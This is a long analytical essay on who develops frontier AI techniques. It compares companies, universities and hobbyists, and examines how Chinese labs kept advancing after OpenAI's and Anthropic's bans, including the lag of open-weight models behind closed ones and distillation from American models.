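Early access to a new level of ability would be the hardest thing for outsiders to replace. AI Dungeon players found step-by-step prompting within weeks of getting GPT-3 because the effect barely existed in smaller models. If outsiders had to wait for an open model of similar ability, they would make such discoveries later, and lab staff with access to unreleased models would have longer to make them first. Closing APIs would therefore shift some of this work to the labs. It would slow frontier progress only if the labs missed things that outsiders would have found, and in the cases discussed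 here, the labs were usually already working on something similar.

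## Where the techniques inside large models came from

YaRN, Muon and step-by-step prompting are well known partly because outsiders contributed to them, so they can't show how common such contributions are. A fairer test is to list the techniques in a finished model and look up who developed each one.

### A catalog of 36 techniques

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pre-training techniques used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024, including techniques they inherited from earlier versions. The techniques range from the transformer to methods for splitting a training run across thousands of chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly wanted to know whether legal limits on compute would slow the discovery of new techniques, so he estimated how much compute the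 experiments in each technique's original paper had used.

Barnett also labelled each technique by sector. Companies developed 29 of the 36 and universities seven. None came from an independent experimenter.

The seven academic techniques include AdamW, byte-pair encoding (which splits text into tokens) and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. The universities' real share is probably somewhat larger, because Barnett gives each technique only one label and joint work can be counted as industry. For example, Barnett labels LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that Tim Dettmers published with Meta researchers, as an industry technique, though Dettmers was at the University of Washington.

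Much of this work needed little compute. Barnett calculates that about half the techniques would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than GPT-2's training run used, or if nobody could own more than eight H100 chips, the number used by entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun. So a shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why independent experimenters are missing from the catalog. But Barnett could count only published experiments, and including unpublished failures would raise the compute estimates.

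The limits on compute and on chips rule out different techniques. One method for training across a large cluster took almost no total computation to test, but it needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s. Only about a dozen techniques fit under both limits, according to the figures in Barnett's appendix. Universities developed five of that dozen but only two of the other two dozen, so they did far better where experiments needed less compute and fewer chips.

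Cheap experiments have become rarer. Excluding techniques that needed almost no computation, the compute used to develop a typical technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold, so the cost of a typical set of experiments almost doubled every year. All eight techniques in the catalog from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2's training run. Barnett expects that, if the trend continues, the median technique in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. That would cost roughly $1.4 million, assuming typical efficiency and a price of $2 an hour for an H100.

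### Two techniques with links to Reddit

The count of zero for independent experimenters is slightly too low because Barnett's catalog omits YaRN. DeepSeek used YaRN, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) confirms, and kept the two thresholds, 1 and 32 full circles, that Peng and colleagues had recommended for Llama models. Barnett may have left YaRN out because DeepSeek applied it after the main pre-training run. That would be debatable, since DeepSeek describes it in the chapter on pre-training and the catalog includes other techniques for longer contexts.

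One of these is a higher base for rotary embeddings, which Meta raised from 10,000 to 500,000 in Llama 3. Barnett credits the change to *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, which a Meta team (Xiong, Liu and colleagues) published in late September 2023. Meta cites the same paper in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so Barnett followed the developer's own account. But bloc97 had posted a formula on Reddit for raising the base about three months before the Meta team's paper. *Extending LLMs’ Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) lists both methods as changes to the base.

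Meta's team may well have had the idea independently. In early tests, Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 to repeat the first sentence of a text. It failed beyond 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training on long documents, and they suspected the rotary embeddings were the cause. They also trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on an additional 400 billion tokens, which bloc97 could not do.

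Barnett estimates that the Meta paper used about 10²² FLOP of compute, roughly five times as much as GPT-2's training run. bloc97 used almost no compute to come up with the formula at lunchtime, so nearly all of it went into showing that the idea worked at scale. The catalog's compute figures therefore better reflect how much compute labs use before they trust an idea than how much it takes to come up with one.

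Adding YaRN to the catalog and crediting independent experimenters with both techniques would raise their share from zero to 2 of 37, or 5%. This estimate is generous because YaRN's lead authors had joined Nous Research by the time they published, so Barnett might have labelled it as industry. However, Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own colleagues, which would hide outsiders' contributions. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 techniques in the catalog that it used for V3.

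The choice of models also affects the result. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW, so Muon is not in the catalog, but a catalog based on Kimi K2 would include it. Barnett also left out post-training and could not see the techniques closed labs keep private. Including post-training might raise outsiders' share, because experiments there have usually needed less compute. Private techniques would probably lower it, since most of them presumably came from the labs' own staff.

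### An earlier count of company research

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, made a similar list for the ten largest language models that developers had publicly documented by June 2023, including Google's PaLM and the first LLaMA. They found 26 techniques that companies had introduced and that at least one of the ten models used. Google, not counting DeepMind, introduced 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three.

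This is a useful history of which companies led, but it can't show how much companies contributed compared with everyone else, because Cottier and colleagues left out purely academic work, such as the Adam optimizer.

Cottier and colleagues' list covers some post-training and prompting, but their rule for assigning credit made it hard for outsiders to appear. They credited each technique to the earliest publication introducing it that they could reach by following citations back from a survey of the field or one of the models' papers. They therefore credited step-by-step prompting to Google's 2022 paper rather than to the AI Dungeon players. They admit some of their choices are "somewhat arbitrary". They had several candidates for the origin of one common design change, and dropped weight decay because its roots may go back to a 1943 mathematics paper.

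### How much each technique was worth

Both lists count the transformer as one technique, the same as a new way of splitting text into tokens. To weigh techniques against each other, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only

C/f.

The gain is then f. If the old method takes 100 chip-hours and the new one takes 50, the gain is 2. In theory gains multiply, so two techniques with gains of 2 and 3 would have a combined gain of 6.

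In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT (2025) found that some algorithmic gains depend heavily on how much compute a developer has. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the leading design for language models before the transformer. As compute grows, the error of either design falls towards a floor that no model can get below. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap between the error and this floor by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM.

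That seemingly minor difference compounds. In the experiments, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM rose from about 8 to 29 as the target became harder. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 77 at the amounts of compute common in 2017.

The study's other scale-dependent change is in how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and other OpenAI researchers recommended using most of it for a larger model. Under their formula, ten times the compute calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much training text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. Following the older advice wasted little compute in runs of the size that Kaplan's team had studied, but a lot in bigger ones.

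Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from LSTMs to the methods of 2023 at 3,360, for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction for 3.7. Together they make

352 × 3.7 ≈ 1,302.

Because the gains multiply, the way to divide the credit is to compare logarithms:

log(1,302) / log(3,360) ≈ 3.11 / 3.53 ≈ 88%.

All the smaller improvements in the reconstruction share what remains:

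3,360 / 1,302 ≈ 2.6.

Most of this factor of 2.6 comes from mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. The team took the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts from other papers. The remaining factor of about 1.3 comes from several well-known refinements, including rotary embeddings and better placement of the step that keeps numbers inside the model at a steady size.

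These refinements had looked more valuable when tested separately. Rotary embeddings alone gave a gain of 1.44. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but the team measured only 1.33 when it tested the refinements together. Combining results from separate tests is likely to overstate the total benefit of many community improvements in the same way.

Google produced the transformer, and DeepMind, which had the same parent company, produced the Chinchilla correction. On these numbers, people who contribute refinements were competing for a small part of the total. But Barnett estimates that the experiments in the transformer paper used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do today in a little over a day. The most valuable technique in the study therefore did not require a giant cluster, not counting whatever its inventors tried and abandoned. The Chinchilla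 study took about 2,600 times as much compute.

### How far to trust the 88%

The estimate is much less certain than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and projected the results to far larger ones. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, described this as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. In a sensitivity test, the team made the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement 25% larger or smaller while keeping the small-scale results fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain.

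The study also stops at 2023. It therefore excludes Muon and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, where the pattern could be different.

The team ran no experiments on datasets, which may be a bigger omission. Epoch AI thinks better data may explain a large part of the measured progress. It notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with techniques that help only at larger scale. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to a larger training run, and describes the model's design as close to Llama 2's.

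Only four of the 36 techniques in Barnett's catalog concern data or tokenization. If data matters most, the catalogs and the MIT experiments both leave out much of the most important work. But including that work probably wouldn't show that independent experimenters drive frontier progress. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Volunteers can build a good set of problems, but they can't match that spending.

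Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow new techniques dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues at MIT warn that such limits might slow progress substantially. Both could be right, because a researcher with eight chips can discover a technique whose benefits mostly appear in a run on thousands of chips.

The same discovery can therefore help some people much more than others. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have improved the efficiency of a 10¹⁶ FLOP training run by a total factor of only about 20, compared with thousands for a large run. A hobbyist who trains small models from scratch has benefited much less from a decade of research than a frontier lab has. Someone who downloads a finished model avoids this problem, because another organisation has already paid for the large run.

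### Labs are automating their own research

The techniques in Barnett's catalog date from 2014 to 2024, when people still did most of the work of building and running experiments. That is changing quickly inside frontier labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

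The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices customers pay, up from a little over $600 two months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. Few independent experimenters could pay anything close to either amount, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices. METR estimated all the human labour behind the NanoGPT speedrun records at $250,000. At $2,400 a day, one researcher uses that much AI in about five months of working days.

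In a survey of OpenAI's staff, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. The median answer to a separate question about headcount was 40% of the team.

More agents could reduce outsiders' share of new techniques by letting labs run the small experiments that hobbyists used to run for them. There is some evidence of this. Help Net Security reports that experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used its Codex agent more and had more compute. In the speedrun, agents were already good at tuning and combining known methods, which is how human entrants set many of the records.

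*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those in post-training and safety credit people with all the main ideas. Some pre-training researchers have developed ideas jointly with Codex, and one reported that an agent had suggested important ones.

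Anthropic seems to be speeding up too. In November 2026, METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

Independent experimenters' share of contributions is probably shrinking, because labs can run far more agents than they can and have more compute to test the agents' suggestions. If labs speed up, that share falls even when independent experimenters contribute as much as before.

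This is still an inference, because Barnett's catalog ends in 2024. OpenAI's figures also measure activity better than they measure discoveries. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress. The success rates depend partly on which tasks people choose to give the agents. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models, so the labs still need people for plenty of work.

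### Who published first and what would have happened anyway

Counts like Barnett's show who published the techniques used in a particular set of models. For Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, companies published most of them, universities published a minority, and independent experimenters published at most a couple. These counts don't measure how much later a technique would have arrived without the contributor who published it.

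Crediting position interpolation to a single source would misrepresent how much the hobbyist kaiokendev mattered. A catalog that credited Meta would make kaiokendev look irrelevant, while one that credited kaiokendev would make the hobbyist look essential, even though Meta had the method ready regardless.

Outsiders can also contribute without being credited in a catalog. Barnett lists rotary embeddings as an industry technique because Jianlin Su worked for a company. That label is correct, but if EleutherAI's volunteers led other labs to adopt the idea a few months sooner, a count of inventors would not include their contribution.

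Estimating outsiders' effect on frontier progress would require two numbers for each technique: its compute-equivalent gain and how much later labs would have had it without outsiders. Suppose outsiders developed a technique with a gain of 1.1 three months before a lab would have. Without them, the lab would have needed 10% more compute for the same result until its own team developed the technique three months later. A technique with a gain of 2 that arrived a year early would matter far more. Barnett provides neither number, nor do Cottier and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate only the gain.

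Barnett's catalog is also of limited use for predicting what happens when a lab closes its API, because it covers only pre-training. It leaves out prompting and agents, where outsiders depend most on models accessed through an API.

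## Chinese labs after OpenAI and Anthropic closed their services to China

OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in September 2025. Chinese labs have kept releasing better models since. Their progress is probably the best evidence for the second claim, that restrictions hurt outsiders while China advances anyway, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, mainly because neither ban fully cut the labs off.

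### What the bans covered and what they left open

In late June 2024, developers in China posted screenshots of a notice in which OpenAI said it had detected API traffic from an unsupported region and would start blocking it on 9 July. TechNode (2024) listed mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran among the affected regions.

OpenAI's 2024 ban on access from China mostly enforced an existing rule, since the company had never officially served the country. According to Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there from the start, but API requests often got through. Lu expected the ban to hurt people who built apps on ChatGPT and developers who trained their own models on OpenAI's outputs.

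GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that OpenAI gave no specific reason for the move. Lu suggested that the company might be acting ahead of new US rules on selling AI through the cloud, or might be worried that Chinese developers would use its outputs to improve their own models.

The biggest gap was Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, because companies in China could still rent OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. On 25 June Microsoft's official WeChat account published a guide to switching. Lu reports that customers found this easy, and that some used the models to train their own, which Microsoft said broke its terms. Developers who used servers outside China noticed no immediate change, according to Caixin Global (2024).

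Anthropic also refused to serve China, but Chinese companies kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025, it therefore banned companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned by firms headquartered in those regions. The Decoder reported that the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

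Anthropic explained its restrictions in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and it worried that these companies would use Claude to advance their own AI, including through distillation.

An ownership rule only works if Anthropic knows who its customers are. A banned company can get someone else to buy access, and Anthropic later accused several Chinese labs of collecting Claude's outputs through fake accounts.

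### Where Chinese developers went

Chinese companies saw OpenAI's 2024 ban as a chance to win customers. Baidu offered OpenAI's users free migration to its Ernie models, Alibaba offered free tokens, and Zhipu announced a "special migration program", according to BTW Media's *OpenAI terminates API service to China*. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* noted that many Chinese start-ups had relied on OpenAI, but that Alibaba's Qwen2 was already available.

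Chinese labs could also use American weights. They had been borrowing Llama's design since 2023, when the Beijing start-up 01.AI used it for its Yi-34B model. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, Yi-34B scored 117, slightly above the largest Llama 2 at 113 but well below the first GPT-4 at 126.

Two weeks after OpenAI's block took effect, Meta released the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for anyone to download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had first reached Llama 3.1's score 71 days earlier. A Chinese developer who lost GPT-4o in July 2024 could therefore replace it that month with an American model that OpenAI could not withdraw.

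By 2025 Chinese companies had less need for Llama. They rushed to put DeepSeek's R1 into their products after its release in January, and Qwen became the leading family of open models, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

On the day the ban began, Global Times' *OpenAI ban expected to spur domestic Chinese LLM development despite short-term impact* (2024) had predicted such a shift. Global Times is a state newspaper with every reason to sound confident, but the forecast was about right. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) also linked the growth of Chinese models to the absence of American services. The extra customers probably helped, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were all training large models before the ban, so it didn't create these competitors.

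### The case that Chinese labs would have advanced anyway

Much of the talent at Chinese labs is home-grown. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time in the United States. DeepSeek may not be typical, though. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

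Chinese labs also publish inventions that they didn't get from an API. Two from DeepSeek, multi-head latent attention and GRPO, are now standard tools for open-weight developers.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, saves memory. While a model works through a text, it stores a key for every earlier token, plus a value that holds the information attention passes on. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, and each head uses keys and values of 128 numbers. Ordinary attention would have to store

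2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers

per token in each layer. DeepSeek stores one compressed list of 512 numbers instead, from which every head can reconstruct its own keys and values. It adds 64 numbers for the rotary position information, which the model has to handle separately. That makes 576 numbers, or 57 times fewer. For a text of 128,000 tokens, across all 61 layers and at two bytes per number, the memory drops from about 512 gigabytes to 9.

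The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage a bit, because most labs had already moved on from ordinary attention. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, groups of 16 heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek's design needs about 3.6 times less memory per layer than that, which is still a big saving for a company with a limited supply of chips.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from February 2024, makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO removes the second model. The first model answers the same question several times, and the software compares the answers with each other. An answer with reward r gets the score

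A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem because every attempt has the same reward, so developers need problems that the model solves some of the time.

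DeepSeek used GRPO to turn V3, its December 2024 model, into R1 a month later. It trained an experimental version without worked examples, and that model's accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning model, o1, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it. But o1 had come out four months earlier, and knowing that an approach works helps a lab that is short of compute. V3's training data also included web pages with text generated by OpenAI's models.

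Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 896 small sub-networks, of which the model uses 16 at a time. The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* describes two further inventions, Kimi delta attention and attention residuals, which help information persist through the model's layers. Moonshot estimates that K3 turns extra compute and data into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did a year before. If so, Moonshot's efficiency improved faster than the 1.6 to 1.7 times a year that METR cites for the whole field.

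Some people thought K3 proved that Chinese labs no longer needed American models. Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that distillation had contributed at most a small part of K3's ability and that Chinese companies are simply very good at building models. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, also thought distillation alone couldn't explain K3's ability. The blogger Zvi agreed in *On Kimi K3* that distillation explained far from all of it, but thought Moonshot had clearly trained on Claude's outputs. He estimated that K3 was about six months behind the frontier and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly what the existing trend for Chinese models predicted.

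### How far behind they are

Raschka measures how far an open model trails closed ones by counting the days from when a closed model first had the same score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since.

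Other researchers have used different tests and different rules:

| When | Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2023 | 3 months on average |
| Spring 2026 | US government, reported by The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | 8 months |
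| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed models before it | 3 months |

Chinese models were seven months behind, while open models, many of them Chinese, were only three. The gaps differ because the best open models of 2023 and 2024 were often American ones such as Llama, and Chinese labs were much further behind then.

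The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the choice of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In mathematics, V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. The Decoder suggests that CAISI may have political reasons to stress an American lead. Still,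 open models usually trail by more on private tests, as V4 Pro did on CAISI's.

Easy tests also make gaps between models hard to see. Scientific American, covering Stanford's 2025 AI Index, reported that Chinese models trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on a standard exam in 2023 and had since caught up. But such an exam can't distinguish between good models once most of them get nearly everything right.

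In cybersecurity the gap is larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that the gap grew again in the autumn.

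Gaps in points are even easier to misread than gaps in months. At the end of April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. By November, the best closed model scored 65 on the firm's index and the best open-weight model scored 47, so the gap had tripled from 6 points to 18.

Chinese labs probably didn't fall that far back in half a year. Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests in between. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), while its successor, Fable 5.1, scored about 53 on a later version of the index. The top score also depends on how much the user is willing to spend. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi noted that Fable 5.2 led in late November only at its maximum setting, and that one step down the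 leading models were tied at 62. Raschka used a separate Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, which is better suited to measuring a lag.

All these figures cover models the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

### What a steady lag does and doesn't show

Suppose a Chinese lab always matches what the frontier could do four months ago. It must be improving about as fast as the frontier, so "China will keep advancing" is true. But the lab could be inventing everything itself from a slightly later start, or copying each advance four months late, and a chart of its progress would look the same either way. If the frontier stopped moving, the lab would catch up in both cases, but it would move ahead only if it had been inventing its own advances.

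The Chinese labs' progress presumably comes from both copying and invention. Latent attention and GRPO are real inventions, and K3 ranked first in a public comparison of how well models design web pages, ahead of every American model, which is hard to achieve by copying alone.

The cybersecurity results fit the copying explanation better. CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested K3 on 41 security flaws in Google's Chrome browser. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the test as measuring whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did in 20 cases.

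The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. Customers get versions with the safeguards on, so Moonshot would have had trouble collecting answers to hacking tasks to train on. That could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at ordinary programming. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking skills, and copying doesn't easily explain why the UK institute saw the gap narrow after 2025.

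The bans can't show how much access to American models helps Chinese labs, because there is no comparison between labs that had access and similar labs that didn't. Azure stayed open after OpenAI's block, overseas servers still worked, and Llama 3.1 came out two weeks later. Chinese labs made progress in 2024 and 2025 with restricted, inconvenient access to American models, but that is little evidence of how they would do with none.

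A moderate effect would also be very hard to detect. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months, up to October 2025, to four months in early 2026, after Anthropic's tighter ban. The ban could have slowed Chinese labs by a few weeks, but chance, the timing of releases or China's chip shortage could also explain the rise. Nobody can detect a one-month effect when the choice of rule for measuring the lag can alone change the estimate from four months to six.

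There is also a problem with assuming that the lag will stay as it is. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could handle. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives its figures, which have open models doubling that length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. A lag of 4.4 months then means that closed models can handle tasks

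2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7

times as long. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, and Mozilla's technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Lambert doubts the simple story that China is sure to catch up. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) he expects closed labs to pull ahead in some areas by training on feedback from their many users, and thinks the long-term outcome depends more on revenue than on ability.

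A constant lag can become more serious, too. As Zvi put it, the months are "denser" now, meaning that more happens in each one.

There is no sign that either ban slowed the frontier labs. OpenAI released o1 two months after blocking China. It lost some customers there, but it wasn't relying on Chinese developers for research it could not do itself.

### What came back to the West

Chinese labs kept publishing weights and methods after the bans, and Western developers used them heavily. Qwen passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026. Developers often build new models by modifying an existing one. The ATOM Project, which tracks open models, estimates that 70% of these derivatives came from Qwen, according to Technically. Llama's share fell from about 40% to about 10%.

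Companies use Chinese models as well. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied a lot on Qwen because it was fast and cheap. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one. But several people told Understanding AI that their organisations had ruled out Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons.

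On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight ones, by Mozilla's count. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter about a year earlier, between May and September 2025. People seem to use Chinese models for large amounts of cheap, repetitive work and pay American labs for the hard tasks.

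Western labs have also adopted Chinese methods. The French company Mistral trained its first reasoning models with a modified version of GRPO in 2025, and later used DeepSeek's latent attention in a large open model. American open-weight developers have likewise adopted Moonshot's work on Muon. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training a new model partly on the outputs of Qwen and of open models from Google and OpenAI. It is not public whether GPT, Claude or Gemini use any Chinese techniques. Their engineers are unlikely to have ignored a published way to cut memory use, but they may well have had their own equivalents.

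Independent experimenters in the West have therefore gained a lot from labs that OpenAI and Anthropic shut out. But people with ordinary hardware gain less than the headline lag suggests. K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it uses at least 64 specialised chips. In the same report, the best open model that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on one server scored 10 below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on home graphics cards take a year or less to match frontier models.

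## Training on American models' outputs, and the defenses of 2026

Neither ban stopped Chinese labs from training on answers collected from American models. During 2026 the American labs tried to block this directly. In November, people familiar with two Chinese labs told Reuters what had happened since, and their account is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that China advances regardless of restrictions.

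### How one model learns from another

In distillation, developers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that trains on the answers the student.

"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* traces to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. In that version, the student model learns to match all the teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher assigns a 90% probability to "Paris" as the next word and 4% to "Lyon", the student trains on both numbers. Companies don't reveal enough of these probabilities through their APIs, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a lab that uses another company's model as the teacher has to train on the text alone.

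The lab collects a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and throws out the answers that fail its checks. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, as in pre-training. Answers that include the teacher's written reasoning are the most useful, because the student is then trained on the steps as well as the result. These datasets have grown quickly. Alpaca's 52,000 examples came to about 10 million tokens in 2023, while OpenThoughts 3, a public reasoning dataset from 2025, has about 10 billion.

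Much of the saving in compute comes from skipping failed attempts. With GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and gets eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 8%.

Suppose the lab first trains the model on a teacher's solutions to similar problems, and its success rate rises to 25%. The chance becomes

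1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%.

The same compute now produces a useful lesson about 12 times as often. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this effect a flywheel, because a model that starts out stronger gains more from the reinforcement learning that follows.

DeepSeek measured something similar in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With long reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47% on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Training it instead on answers from DeepSeek's R1 gave a score of 72.6% and used much less compute.

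A lab that pays to use another company's model as a teacher also does part of the work on someone else's chips. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, which suits companies that have the money for more chips but can't get enough of them.

According to CNAS, labs also use stronger models to clean training data and to grade a student model's attempts. A grade is much less useful than a page of reasoning, but American companies count each as one exchange in the figures they publish.

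### Inventing, copying or distilling

An April 2026 Epoch AI essay examined how much each way of catching up could help labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A better method helps the poorer lab catch up only if it benefits that lab more than the richer one.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't do that. A shortage of chips pushes labs towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek's latent attention and GRPO are two that worked well. A frontier lab may be more cautious, because a failed experiment in a huge training run costs it more. But it can test far more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

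Copying can be fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But even a lab that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the frontier kept moving, and rich labs can also copy poorer ones.

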